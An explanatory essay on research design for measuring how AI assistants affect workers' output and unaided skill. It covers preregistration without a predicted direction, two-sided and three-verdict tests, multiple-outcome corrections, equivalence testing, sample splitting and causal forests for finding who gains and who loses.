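# Studying the effects of deployed AI when their direction is not known in advance

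## Why the direction of AI's effects on work is hard to state in advance

AI assistants, most of which run on large language models, draft text, write computer code or answer questions. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists run experiments to measure how these tools affect the amount people produce, its quality, the time it takes, and what people can still do once the tool is gone. The results often point in more than one direction. In a three-month trial with patent attorneys, described in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, AI improved the work of both juniors and seniors, but only the seniors ended up with better judgment than colleagues who had worked without it. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the wider evidence and found productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments,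 but they called the evidence on inequality between workers inconclusive.

Many fields now expect researchers to write down what they think they will find before they see any data. Mixed results make this awkward in studies of AI at work, because researchers often cannot say whether the effect will be a gain or a loss.

### How an experiment measures an effect

In a randomized experiment, chance decides who gets the treatment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers list real jobs waiting in their own software projects. For nearly every job, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. If programmers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI only on the easy jobs, which would have gone quickly anyway. Because the coin flip decided instead, any difference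 between the two sets of jobs, beyond what luck would produce, comes from the AI.

That study was a field experiment, in which people did their own work in its usual setting. Laboratory experiments, in which people do a task the researcher has set, are cheaper to run and easier to score but less like the job. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programmers built a very basic web server, a task that probably resembled much of the AI's training data. Field experiments can also mislead when they use by-products of the work to measure productivity. If the measure is lines of code, an AI that writes wordier code will appear to raise productivity.

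Studies usually report the average treatment effect as their main result. If Y(1) is a person's outcome with AI and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it, the average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) across everyone in the study. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person doing one task at one time. Randomization still allows researchers to estimate the average effect, because each group's mean can stand in for what the other group's mean would have been, but it doesn't reveal the effect on each individual.

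A different random assignment would have produced a slightly different estimate, so researchers report a confidence interval around it. If they repeated the experiment many times, a stated share of the intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true value. If the interval runs from a 10% loss to a 15% gain, researchers can't tell from the data whether the effect is a loss or a gain.

Studies that score quality or skill often report effects in standard deviations (SD), where 1 SD is roughly how far a typical score falls from the average. In *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people practised writing job-application letters with or without AI, then all took a test without it. Those who had practised with AI scored 0.38 SD (not 38%) higher than those who had practised alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size would move a writer from the middle of the group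 to about the 65th percentile.

### An average of zero

Suppose 100 programmers each need ten hours for a task without AI. With AI, 50 of them need eight hours and the other 50 need twelve. The average treatment effect is (50 × −2 + 50 × 2) / 100, which is zero. A manager would be wrong to conclude from this average that AI makes no difference, because it changed every programmer's time by two hours.

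A bigger study only makes the mistaken conclusion look firmer. Suppose task times ordinarily have a standard deviation of two hours, and an experimenter compares these 100 programmers with 100 similar ones who work without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average time runs from about −0.7 to +0.7 hours. With a hundred times as many people, it shrinks to about ±0.07 hours. The only visible sign of what happened is that times in the AI group vary more (an SD of about 2.8 hours instead of 2), but a wider spread can have other causes.

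Knowing where to split the sample does help. If the 50 who gain are newcomers to the project and the 50 who lose are veterans, comparing people within each group recovers the two-hour gain and the two-hour loss. Statisticians call effects that differ between people, tasks or settings heterogeneous treatment effects. When the effect is positive for one group and negative for another, they call this crossing effects or a qualitative interaction.

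The sign of an average effect can depend on whether the researcher measures speed or time. Becker and colleagues note that words like "speedup" properly refer to rates, while their own study measured time. If a task takes 10 hours without AI, and AI leads half of the workers to do 20% more work per hour and the other half 20% less, the faster group would finish in 8.3 hours and the slower group in 12.5. Average speed would not change, but average time would rise by 4%.

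### Skill compression and skill loss

The choice of outcome matters just as much, and here a single phrase causes trouble. People use "skill compression" for two different things.

Skill compression in the stricter sense is a narrowing of the gap in measured output between stronger and weaker workers. *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (2025) formalizes this as "productivity compression": if two workers produce P₁ and P₂ alone, and P′₁ and P′₂ with AI, compression measures how much smaller |P′₂ − P′₁| is than |P₂ − P₁|. For example, if a junior support agent answers four requests an hour and a senior agent eight, and with AI they answer seven and nine, the gap has halved. If the AI is switched off the next day, both may well return to their earlier rates, because the gap can narrow without the junior learning anything or the senior losing skill. del Rio-Chanona and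 colleagues warn that some of the gains among weaker workers may reflect "passive pasting", or handing in the AI's output unchanged.

Skill loss means that people's unaided skill is lower than it would have been had they not used AI. If the junior agent could handle four requests an hour unaided at the start and can handle five a year later, she has improved. But if a year of ordinary practice would have taken her to six, her skill loss is one request an hour. A before-and-after comparison would show only the improvement, and it would take a comparison group that worked without AI to reveal the loss. Skill loss in this sense includes abilities that people never acquire as well as those that fade. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reports a proposal to call the first "never-skilling" and the second "deskilling".

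Skill compression can occur without skill loss, but it can also hide skill loss. Cline (2026), writing about the training of lawyers, points out that if AI helps the least skilled most, their lack of skill goes unnoticed until they have to work without AI or train someone else. If an experiment records only assisted output, researchers cannot tell whether skill has been lost.

### What researchers put on record

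Preregistration means publicly recording a study's design, outcomes and planned analyses before seeing the data. Researchers usually fill in a form on a website that stamps it with the date. van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, reprint the questions from one popular form, AsPredicted. It asks

- whether any data exist yet,
- what the main question or hypothesis is,
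- what the key outcome is and how the researchers will measure it,
- which conditions participants will face,
- exactly which analyses will address the main question,
- how the researchers will treat outliers and exclusions,
- how many observations they will collect.

A pre-analysis plan is the longer document, often part of the preregistration, that fixes how the researchers will analyse the data. They may depart from it if something unforeseen happens, provided they report the change and the reason.

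*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the registry entry for the patent-lawyer trial, lists the quality of completed tasks among the main outcomes. Independent raters would score each piece of work from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including technical accuracy and clarity. A computer would assign individual lawyers to groups, and the sample would be capped at 350.

These precautions guard against choosing the outcome, subgroup or explanation after seeing the results. Suppose that AI has no effect at all, and that a team measures four outcomes in five subgroups. That makes 20 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm, which the team could then report as a finding, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Fixing the sample size in advance also prevents the team from collecting data until the result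 looks right.

Researchers can also fit a hypothesis to a finding and then present it as a prediction. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice, known as "HARKing", short for hypothesizing after the results are known. Hindsight bias can lead researchers to do this without intending to deceive. Preregistration lets outsiders distinguish confirmatory analysis, which the researchers fixed before they saw the data, from exploratory analysis, which they chose afterwards. Lange and colleagues consider both kinds of analysis essential to science and object to presenting exploration as confirmation.

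Research on AI at work is especially prone to HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), because almost any result can be plausibly explained afterward. Researchers can explain larger gains for novices by saying that the AI supplied what they lacked, and larger gains for experts by saying that they were better at judging its output. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) cites published findings of both kinds. Registering a hypothesis before the study would prevent researchers from fitting it to the results, but confirmatory research, as Lange and colleagues define it, requires a well-grounded hypothesis.

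### Why good grounds may be missing

Sometimes no theory predicts the direction of an effect. Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe large parts of research on language technology as "pre-theoretical", meaning that researchers have observed effects they cannot explain. In such a case, a registered direction would be a guess, and it might be reasonable to ask for more theory before any confirmatory test.

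With AI at work, the difficulty is more often that good theories predict both directions. In the simplest case, an assistant saves time on drafting but adds time for writing instructions and checking the output. If drafting falls from 60 minutes to 20, the worker saves 10 minutes when prompting and checking take 30, but loses 10 when they take 50. Developers report both effects. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of those surveyed in the second round said they spent less time writing code, while reviewing was the only one of six development tasks where the average answer did not lean towards time saved. Of the 67 substantive answers about lost time in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 18% mentioned verifying the output, and one engineer described a point at which "time spent on prompting and reviewing exceeds the time savings". These self-reports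 are weak evidence of the size of either effect but good evidence that both exist. In the 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, the net effect was a slowdown.

AI can also affect unaided skill in two opposing ways. People who let AI do the work get less practice, but they also see more good examples. In experiments by Lira and colleagues, participants who practised with AI made roughly a quarter as many keystrokes as those who practised alone and reported less effort, yet they wrote better letters afterwards without help. In a further experiment, people who only looked at a letter that the AI had revised improved as much as those who had practised with the tool. When the researchers showed the design to 150 people, 65% expected more learning from practising alone. The researchers had registered the correct direction in advance, so competing mechanisms do not make a prediction impossible. But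 their prediction relied on a judgment that good examples would outweigh lost effort for this task and this tool, and the opposite could be true for another task or another learner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) distinguishes a "substitute" mode, in which the tool does the task in place of practice, from a "complement" mode, in which the learner still practises, and an observer cannot tell from the output which one the learner chose.

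More theory does not remove this kind of uncertainty about the sign of an effect. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, a worker's input to a task is x = e + h(s, a), where e is effort and h is the combined contribution of skill s and AI assistance a. Output rises with x at a diminishing rate, and the worker adds effort only until the extra output no longer justifies it, so AI assistance displaces effort. If skill is fixed, output does not fall. But if skill grows through effort, more assistance leads more workers to settle at lower skill levels, and average output can fall even though AI helps at every given level. The sign depends on how strongly assistance affects skill compared with how strongly it affects output. A researcher would need to know those magnitudes before the study to predict the sign, and they are usually what the study sets out to measure.

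Researchers can respond to this difficulty in four ways. They can preregister the outcomes and tests but no direction, so that either a gain or a loss counts as a finding. They can preregister a method for searching the data for who gains and who loses. They can explore the data without registered hypotheses and label the results as exploratory. Or they can preregister forecasts of how likely each result is, then score those forecasts against the data.

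## The case for registering outcomes and tests without predicting a direction

Researchers who register no direction still give up most of their freedom to choose outcomes and tests after seeing the results. In the earlier example, a team that made 20 comparisons when AI had no effect had about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If the team had predicted an improvement in every comparison and counted only improvements as findings, that chance would have fallen to about 40%. If it had named a single comparison in advance without predicting a direction, the chance would have been 5%. Most of the protection comes from fixing the outcome, which researchers can do without knowing which way the effect will go.

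A plan can specify a question, an outcome and a test without predicting a direction. A team might register the question of whether three months of drafting with AI changes how well lawyers draft without it. Raters who don't know which group a lawyer was in would score a two-hour drafting exercise, and the team would compare the two groups' mean scores. The AsPredicted form allows this because researchers can enter either a question or a hypothesis. An employer deciding whether to keep the tool would need to know about a loss at least as much as about a gain.

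### A test with three verdicts

To test an average effect, researchers divide the estimate by its standard error, which measures how far estimates typically differ from the true value by chance. If AI had no effect, this ratio would exceed 1.96 in about 2.5% of experiments and fall below −1.96 in another 2.5%. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, researchers count a ratio beyond either limit as a finding. The two-sided p-value is the probability of getting a ratio at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction, if there were no effect.

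Textbooks usually present the two-sided test as a test of whether the effect is exactly zero. The statistician John Tukey thought that the effects of two treatments always differ at least slightly, so according to the blog Replication Index, zero matters mainly as the boundary between positive and negative effects. In 1960, the psychologist Henry Kaiser proposed that researchers use a two-sided test to choose between three verdicts: up, down or undetermined. Jones and Tukey (2000) made a similar proposal in *A sensible formulation of the significance test*. Gelman (2023), in *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing*, quotes a summary of their proposal in which a p-value above 0.05 means only that "the sign of the difference is not yet determined".

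The chance of declaring the wrong sign is at most half the significance level. Suppose AI truly helps a little and the test uses the 5% level. The researcher gets the sign wrong only if the ratio of the estimate to its standard error falls below −1.96. That would happen 2.5% of the time if the effect were zero, and it happens less often with a true gain, which shifts the distribution of possible ratios upwards. The same reasoning applies to a true loss. With a standard error of 0.15 SD and a true gain of 0.1 SD, about 0.4% of experiments would wrongly show a loss, 10% would correctly show a gain, and the other 90% would leave the direction undetermined.

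This limit applies across all experiments, including the undetermined ones. Errors can be much more common among the experiments that do yield a direction. If the true gain were only 0.02 SD, about 3.4% of experiments would show a gain and 1.8% a loss, so roughly a third of the declared directions would be wrong. Gelman and Francis Tuerlinckx call these Type S (sign) errors. The remedy is a sample large enough to detect effects of a plausible size.

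### What a one-sided test would miss

Researchers who predict an improvement can use a one-sided test, which puts the whole 5% significance level in the upper tail of the distribution. Gibbons and Pratt, in *P values interpretation and methodology*, discuss one-sided p-values for situations where the results that count against the null hypothesis clearly lie in one tail. When AI could either help or harm, results in either tail count against the null hypothesis.

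Suppose that, in a trial with about 90 people in each group, those who practised with AI score 0.4 SD lower on an unaided test than those who practised alone, with a standard error of roughly 0.15. The two-sided p-value is about 0.008, so the researchers can report a loss. If they had committed to a one-sided test for improvement, the p-value would be about 0.996, and they could report only that they had found no improvement. Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, points out that researchers using a one-sided test would have to treat even an extremely negative result as no different from no effect. He thinks most researchers are uncomfortable enough with this to prefer two-sided tests.

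A two-sided test needs about 27% more participants than a one-sided test to have an 80% chance of detecting a given gain. The required sample is proportional to (cut-off + 0.84)², where the cut-off is 1.96 for a two-sided test and 1.645 for a one-sided test, and (1.96 + 0.84)² / (1.645 + 0.84)² is about 1.27. For a gain of 0.4 SD, the two-sided test needs about 196 people instead of 155.

Olken suggests dividing the 5% unequally as a compromise, for example with 4% for gains and 1% for losses. The table compares several designs, each with an 80% chance of detecting a gain of a given size.

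| Share of the distribution that counts as a gain / a loss | Participants needed (one-sided test = 100) | Chance of detecting a loss of the same size | Chance of declaring a direction if the effect is exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / none | 100 | 0% | 5% |
| 4.5% / 0.5% | 104 | 48% | 5% |
| 4% / 1% | 109 | 60% | 5% |
| 2.5% / 2.5% | 127 | 80% | 5% |
| 5% / 5% | 100 | 80% | 10% |

The last row follows from Jones and Tukey's reasoning. If no effect is ever exactly zero, only one end of the distribution can produce the wrong sign, so a researcher willing to accept a 5% risk of that error can allow 5% at each end. The test then no longer needs a 27% larger sample. Readers who think that some effects are zero, or too small to matter, will object that one in ten studies of such effects would still declare a direction. Splitting the error rate unequally between the two ends makes sense for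 a firm that has good reason to expect a gain and wants some protection against a surprise. Where a loss is about as likely as a gain, an equal split is worth using even if it needs a larger sample.

### Two opposite stories from one dataset

*Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) shows what can happen when researchers measure many outcomes without committing to any of them. It evaluated GoBifo, a programme in Sierra Leone that gave villages grants of about $4,667 each and required women and young adults to take part in decisions. Supporters of such programmes expected them to strengthen local institutions, while critics feared that the requirements would slow decisions and that local elites would capture the money.

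The researchers used a computer to assign 118 villages to the programme and 118 to a comparison group, surveyed 2,832 households, and collected 334 outcomes. In 2005, before the programme began, they agreed a list of hypotheses with its staff. In August 2009, before analysing the follow-up data, they archived a detailed plan. Some outcomes came from practical exercises. In one, the survey team gave each village a plastic tarpaulin and returned unannounced five months later to see how people had used it.

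Infrastructure and economic outcomes improved by about 0.30 SD on average. Institutions hardly changed, with an average effect of 0.03 SD (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07). Casey and colleagues then picked results to support two opposite conclusions, to show what they could have written without a plan.

The researchers chose six outcomes for the negative version. People in GoBifo villages were 4 percentage points less likely to have voted in the local election and 11 points less likely to say that everyone had had an equal say over the tarpaulin. The villages were also 12 points less likely to be able to produce the tarpaulin for inspection. These results could be read as "meeting fatigue" after years of compulsory participation. The researchers chose seven other outcomes for the positive version. Membership of women's groups was 6 points higher, for instance, and villages were 14 points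 more likely to have had someone take minutes at their latest meeting. Four of the 13 results were significant only at the 10% level, but each set makes a coherent story, and the researchers call both equally erroneous.

The registered hypotheses did predict a direction, such as "Participation in GoBifo increases trust", although the tests were two-sided. Those predictions would not have prevented the favorable story, and might even have made it look like a confirmation. The commitment to judge each hypothesis by all its outcomes together ruled out both stories.

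The demonstration proves that selective reporting could have produced opposite conclusions, but it doesn't show how often researchers report selectively or how well registration restrains them in practice. Miguel, in *A pre-analysis plan example*, reports that an unregistered World Bank study of the same programme found much more positive effects, but he finds it difficult to tell whether selective reporting played a part.

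### Correcting for several outcomes

Few AI trials have 334 outcomes, but most have several, because quality, speed and unaided skill need not move together. The simplest way to keep the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method, named after the statistician Sture Holm, gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. Suppose a trial yields two-sided p-values of 0.004 for quality, 0.013 for time, 0.030 for unaided skill and 0.200 for job satisfaction. The researchers start with the smallest:

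1. They compare 0.004 with 0.05/4, or 0.0125. It is smaller, so they declare the direction of the effect on quality.
2. They compare 0.013 with 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. It is smaller, so they declare the direction of the effect on time.
3. They compare 0.030 with 0.05/2, or 0.025. It is larger, so they stop and leave both unaided skill and job satisfaction undetermined.

Without a correction they would have declared three directions. With Bonferroni they would have declared only one, because 0.013 is just above 0.0125.

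Holm's method can relax the threshold at each step while keeping the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose AI has no effect on k of the outcomes. When the researchers reach the first of these, at least k outcomes remain on the list, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k p-values falls below 0.05/k is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%.

Casey and colleagues used a related step-down method that also allows for correlations between outcomes. One of their hypotheses, that the programme increased participation in local government, had a p-value of 0.045 by itself and 0.315 after correction for all 12 hypotheses.

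Adding outcomes can increase the number of participants a study needs by more than leaving the direction open does. With a Bonferroni correction for four outcomes, researchers need about 42% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect on any one of them. This is a reason to name very few primary outcomes, the ones that will determine the study's conclusion. A trial of AI at work probably needs two, assisted output and unaided skill, which would require about 21% more participants than a single outcome. Averaging all the outcomes into one index avoids the correction, but a gain in output can then cancel out a loss of skill.

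### When little or no change is the finding

A verdict of "undetermined" doesn't mean that AI made no difference. To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers need an equivalence test, and they must decide beforehand how large an effect would have to be to matter.

Suppose a team registers a margin of 0.2 SD in either direction. It runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss of 0.2 SD or more and the other to rule out a gain of 0.2 SD or more. If both tests succeed, the team can conclude that the average effect lies inside the margin. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2 gives the same answer. An estimate of 0.03 SD with a standard error of 0.08 has an interval from −0.10 to 0.16, which fits. The same estimate with a standard error of 0.15 has an interval from −0.22 to 0.28, so the team could not rule out a meaningful loss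 or a meaningful gain.

Showing equivalence takes a large sample. If the true effect is zero, a team needs about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence with this margin. The choice of margin is also open to abuse, because a wide margin makes harm easy to dismiss. The team should therefore register the margin with a reason for it, such as the smallest loss of skill that would change an employer's decision. Even when the average effect falls inside the margin, the AI may help some people and harm others.

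Researchers can state a confirmatory hypothesis without predicting which method will perform better. For example, Lange and colleagues count "Methods A and B have similar performances" as a confirmatory hypothesis, provided that researchers define "similar" precisely.

### Plans that branch

Researchers often want to ask different follow-up questions after a gain than after a loss, and they can write both sets into the plan. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2025) illustrates this with a trial of deworming and school attendance. If attendance changes significantly, the researchers will check whether the effect lasts into the following year. If it doesn't, they will look at health measures such as anaemia.

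A trial of how AI use affects unaided skill could register a follow-up for each of three possible results. If the trial found a loss, the team would test whether the people who had practised least lost the most. If it found a gain, the team would repeat the skill test some months later. If the result was undetermined, the team would run the equivalence test. Registering these steps in advance would keep the team from inventing follow-up questions to suit the result.

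Branches can create extra chances of a false alarm. Suppose that the treatment in the deworming example affects neither attendance nor anaemia. The researchers have a 5% chance of a false alarm on attendance and, if that test finds nothing, another 5% chance on anaemia. The total is nearly 10% if the two tests are independent. They can keep the total to 5% by splitting the 5% between the tests. They don't need to split it if they test the second outcome only after finding an effect on the first, because a false alarm on the second would then require one on the first.

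Researchers cannot foresee every branch of an analysis. Sarfati and Vilfort describe a 31-page plan for an experiment on sleep among the urban poor. To test whether sleep made people more attentive to pay incentives, the researchers varied how visible those incentives were. They left part of the analysis open because it depended on whether, and how quickly, people would respond to the variation. Studies of AI assistants face a similar problem when nobody knows in advance how much participants will use the tool.

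### How detailed a plan should be

Economists have long disagreed about how much researchers should write down in advance. Olken imagines a paper with ten follow-up tables, where each result could be positive, zero or negative and determines what the researcher asks next. Covering every path would mean planning 3¹⁰, or 59,049, regressions. Many early plans in economics ran to more than 50 pages. Olken argues that researchers who plan for so many possibilities may neglect the analyses that turn out to matter.

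This is a strong objection to complete plans, but a weak one to a plan that branches only once. Olken himself describes a moderate alternative, in which researchers register one or a few primary outcomes and explore the rest openly. He still worries that journals will dismiss the exploratory part, even though social scientists can rarely afford a second trial to confirm it. In 2014 the US National Science Foundation had about $102 million for social and economic sciences, compared with about $30 billion for the National Institutes of Health.

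Banerjee, Duflo, Olken and colleagues argue in *In Praise of Moderation* (2020) that the basic fields of the American Economic Association's trial registry are often enough. They point out that writing a long plan takes time away from piloting questions or checking the randomization, and that some experiments might never happen if researchers had to plan everything. They advise researchers to admit uncertainty in the plan and explain why they are unsure. A plan that leaves the direction open follows this advice.

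They make exceptions where researchers could measure the outcome in many ways, where differences between subgroups are central, or where someone involved has a stake in the result. Many trials of AI at work meet all three conditions. The quality of a legal draft has no standard measure, novices and experts may respond differently (which calls for a registered method of searching for subgroups), and the company that sells the tool may be a partner in the trial. Their plans can still be short, but they should define the outcome exactly. Olken's rule of thumb is that two programmers working independently should be able to use the plan to construct the same outcome variable without asking questions.

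A registered plan can also become unworkable, for example if the vendor replaces the model halfway through an AI trial. Casey and colleagues would let researchers deviate if they disclose exactly what they had planned and when, and release their data. They also suggest registering rules for later decisions, such as dropping any measure on which almost everyone gives the same answer. Banerjee and colleagues propose a separate public report that gives as many of the planned results as possible, so that the paper can concentrate on what the researchers learned. In a 2023 survey that Sarfati and Vilfort cite, 83% of experimental economists supported deviations if researchers disclosed them, though 74% wanted clearer norms.

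Critics also fear that plans discourage discovery. Olken repeats the economist William Easterly's joke that evaluators declared Columbus's voyage a failure because he had registered "Reach the Indies" as his outcome. A plan that leaves the direction open covers one common kind of surprise, a loss where everyone expected a gain, because the test that finds the loss was registered. It doesn't help with outcomes that nobody thought to measure. Banerjee and colleagues argue that researchers should publish unplanned results and that readers should treat them like results from any study without a plan.

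Sarfati and Vilfort propose a stricter treatment, in which researchers state why they reported an unplanned result and adjust the result accordingly. Suppose they report an estimate only because its two-sided p-value is below 0.05. If there were no effect, p-values below 0.05 would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so the adjusted p-value is the observed one divided by 0.05. An observed 0.045 becomes 0.9, while 0.0005 becomes 0.01 and remains convincing. Researchers who deviate from their plan for reasons unrelated to the data, such as a new statistical method, need no adjustment.

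In *Pre-Analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible*, Coffman and Niederle (2015) weigh pre-analysis plans against hypothesis registries and replications. The claim in their title is reasonable for short online writing tasks, which other teams can rerun in weeks. It is weaker for a trial that takes months inside a firm, especially since a team that repeats the trial a year later will probably be testing a different AI model.

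A deeper objection is that if researchers predict no direction, their result can't count against any theory. If Tukey was right that effects are never exactly zero, then "AI changes unaided skill" is always true, and researchers can find an explanation for either a gain or a loss after seeing it. They can answer much of this objection by registering what each theory predicts. In the letter-writing experiments by Lira and colleagues, for instance, a gain would have supported the theory that people learn from the AI's examples, and a loss would have supported the theory that they lose practice. The researchers would not have had to choose between the theories in advance. But both effects may occur at once, and then the direction of the result would show only which was stronger. To separate them, researchers would need another group, such as one that sees the AI's examples but does all the writing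 itself.

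## The case for registering a method that finds who gains and who loses

A test of the average effect will miss gains and losses that cancel out. Researchers who suspect which groups gain and which lose can define those groups in the plan, for example as novices and experts, and test the effect in each. But AI's effect on a lawyer's drafting might depend on her experience, her field, her past use of AI or how carefully she checks her work, and researchers may have no theory about which matters most. In that case they can register the procedure for finding the groups.

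*Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of incentives, text-message reminders and local "ambassadors" to encourage childhood immunization in Haryana, India. The most effective combination raised monthly measles vaccinations by 44%, but it was expensive, so the government wanted to know where it would work best. In their pre-analysis plan, the researchers committed to looking for differences by gender and by village characteristics, such as assets and attitudes to immunization. They didn't single out any village characteristic because they had no specific theory of where to look.

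Medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration require researchers to name subgroups in advance, the usual safeguard against false alarms and a stricter one than registering a method for finding subgroups. Economists often compare subgroups too, and 76 of 189 experiments in leading journals reported at least one subgroup result. But Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that a fixed list of subgroups wastes much of what researchers could learn from a detailed baseline survey. They would use some of the data to find subgroups, then test those subgroups on data not used to find them.

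### Searching in one half and testing in the other

The simplest version is sample splitting. Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, set out a procedure with five steps:

1. The researchers assemble a dataset with every outcome and characteristic they might want to study.
2. An independent third party divides it at random into two parts and hands over only the first.
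3. The researchers explore the first part as freely as they like, present the results and revise their methods.
4. They submit a paper, and referees ask for changes.
5. The editor accepts the paper on the strength of its final list of tests. The researchers then run those tests, unchanged, on the second part and publish the results.

By the last step, the paper has become a detailed pre-analysis plan for data that the researchers have never seen.

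Fafchamps and Labonne calculate how this affects the chance of detecting a real effect. In their main example, researchers consider 100 possible effects, only one of which is real, at 0.2 SD. They have 3,000 people and search half of them, keeping every effect that is significant at the 5% level. The search has about a 97% chance of keeping the real effect, and it also keeps about five false positives. In the second half, the researchers apply a Bonferroni correction for the roughly six remaining tests, and the real effect has about an 89% chance of passing. Its chance of passing both stages is about 87%. For an effect of 0.1 SD, they would need 10,000 people or more to keep that chance above 80%.

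They compare this with a registered plan that covers only ten of the 100 possible effects. If the real effect has a 75% chance of being on that list, splitting does better once the sample exceeds about 2,300. But this comparison favors splitting, because researchers who could list all 100 effects in advance and test them on all 3,000 people with a Bonferroni correction would find the real one about 98% of the time. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only when researchers can't write the list, or when the list would be endless because the groups might depend on combinations of characteristics.

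Fafchamps and Labonne find that splitting the sample evenly gives more power than splitting it 30/70 or 70/30. If colleagues influence one another, the third party should put whole teams into one part or the other, and the sample must be larger. With 20 people to a team and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, finding an effect of 0.2 SD takes about 5,000 people instead of 3,000. When a company owns the data, Fafchamps and Labonne suggest that it release only a random part at first. In an AI trial, that company may also sell the tool, so it would be safer for an outside archive to hold the second part.

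Researchers can register a test of the average effect that uses all participants, and split the sample only to search for who gains and who loses. Because each extra test reduces statistical power, Anderson and Magruder's *Highly Powered Analysis Plans* discusses arranging tests as a "gated tree". For example, a team might first test whether effects differ between people and, only if they do, test whether anyone loses.

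### Causal forests

Researchers searching by hand for who gains and who loses tend to try one characteristic at a time. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) introduced the causal forest, which searches combinations of characteristics.

A forest consists of many trees. To grow one, the algorithm takes a random subset of the participants and finds the dividing line, such as four years' experience, that makes the estimated effect of AI differ most between the two sides. It then divides each side again, perhaps by field of law on one side and by past AI use on the other, and stops when the groups become small. Within each final group, or "leaf", the estimated effect is the mean outcome of people with AI minus that of people without it.

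A tree grown this way will exaggerate the differences between groups. If a few experienced lawyers in the AI group happened to have a bad week, the algorithm may split them off and estimate a loss for them. Wager and Athey therefore use "honest" trees, which use data from some participants to choose the splits and data from others to estimate the effect in each leaf.

A single tree is also unstable, because a slightly different sample can produce quite different lines, so the forest averages over many trees. To predict the effect for one lawyer, the algorithm counts how often each other participant lands in her leaf. It then compares people with and without AI, giving more weight to those who share her leaf more often. Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, add a preliminary step. They fit two ordinary forests, one to predict the outcome and one to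 predict who receives the treatment, and then grow the causal forest on what those predictions leave unexplained.

Wager and Athey proved that the forest's predictions are approximately normally distributed in large samples, so researchers can put a confidence interval around each one. But Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the proof covers only cases with few characteristics. If the number of characteristics grows even as fast as the logarithm of the sample size, no method can reliably find the true pattern without further assumptions that researchers cannot test. Imai and Li (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, also warn that algorithms may miss real differences when samples are small and there are many characteristics.

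Algorithms can also find differences that don't exist. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated a trial with 1,000 people in which the treatment affected nobody. A random forest trained on 500 of them still predicted effects that varied from person to person. A company that relied on such predictions might take AI away from some employees and push others to use it for no reason.

### Testing the predictions

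Chernozhukov and colleagues propose a way to use such predictions without trusting them. The researchers divide the participants at random and train any algorithm they like on one part. For each person in the other part, the algorithm predicts the effect of AI from characteristics recorded before the trial. The researchers then fit this regression to the second part:

Y = α′X₁ + β₁(D − p) + β₂(D − p)(S − S̄) + ε

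- Y is the person's outcome, such as a score on an unaided test.
- D is 1 if the person was assigned to AI and 0 otherwise.
- p is the probability of assignment to AI, which the researchers know because they designed the trial. It may differ between kinds of people.
- S is the effect that the algorithm predicted for this person, and S̄ is the mean of the predictions.
- X₁ is a set of control variables, with coefficients α. It contains a constant, the algorithm's prediction of the person's outcome without AI, p, and p multiplied by S.
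- β₁ is the average treatment effect.
- β₂ measures how well the predictions track the true differences between people.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The regression weights each person by 1/[p(1 − p)], which is the same for everyone if a fair coin decided all assignments. Subtracting p from D makes the treatment terms unrelated to a person's characteristics. Without this subtraction, the regression would generally give the wrong value for β₂, even in a randomized trial.

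In large samples, β₂ equals the covariance between the true and predicted effects divided by the variance of the predictions. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are noise. Suppose the algorithm predicts a gain of 0.3 SD for half of the lawyers and a loss of 0.3 SD for the other half, but the true effects are +0.1 and −0.1 SD. Then β₂ is 0.03/0.09, or one third, and the researchers should shrink every prediction to a third of its size. In the simulated trial where the treatment had no effect, this shrinkage reduced the error of the forest's predictions by 68%.

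If β₂ is clearly above zero, effects differ between people and the algorithm has found some of the pattern. If it isn't, either the effects are much the same for everyone or the algorithm failed to find the differences, and the regression can't show which.

The researchers next sort people in the second part by predicted effect, for instance into five equal groups, and estimate the actual effect in each group. If the lowest fifth did worse with AI than without it, and the highest fifth did better, the researchers have evidence of crossing effects. They then compare the people in these two groups. They might find that those in the lowest fifth averaged 14 years' experience and those in the highest averaged five, but that both groups had used AI about equally often before.

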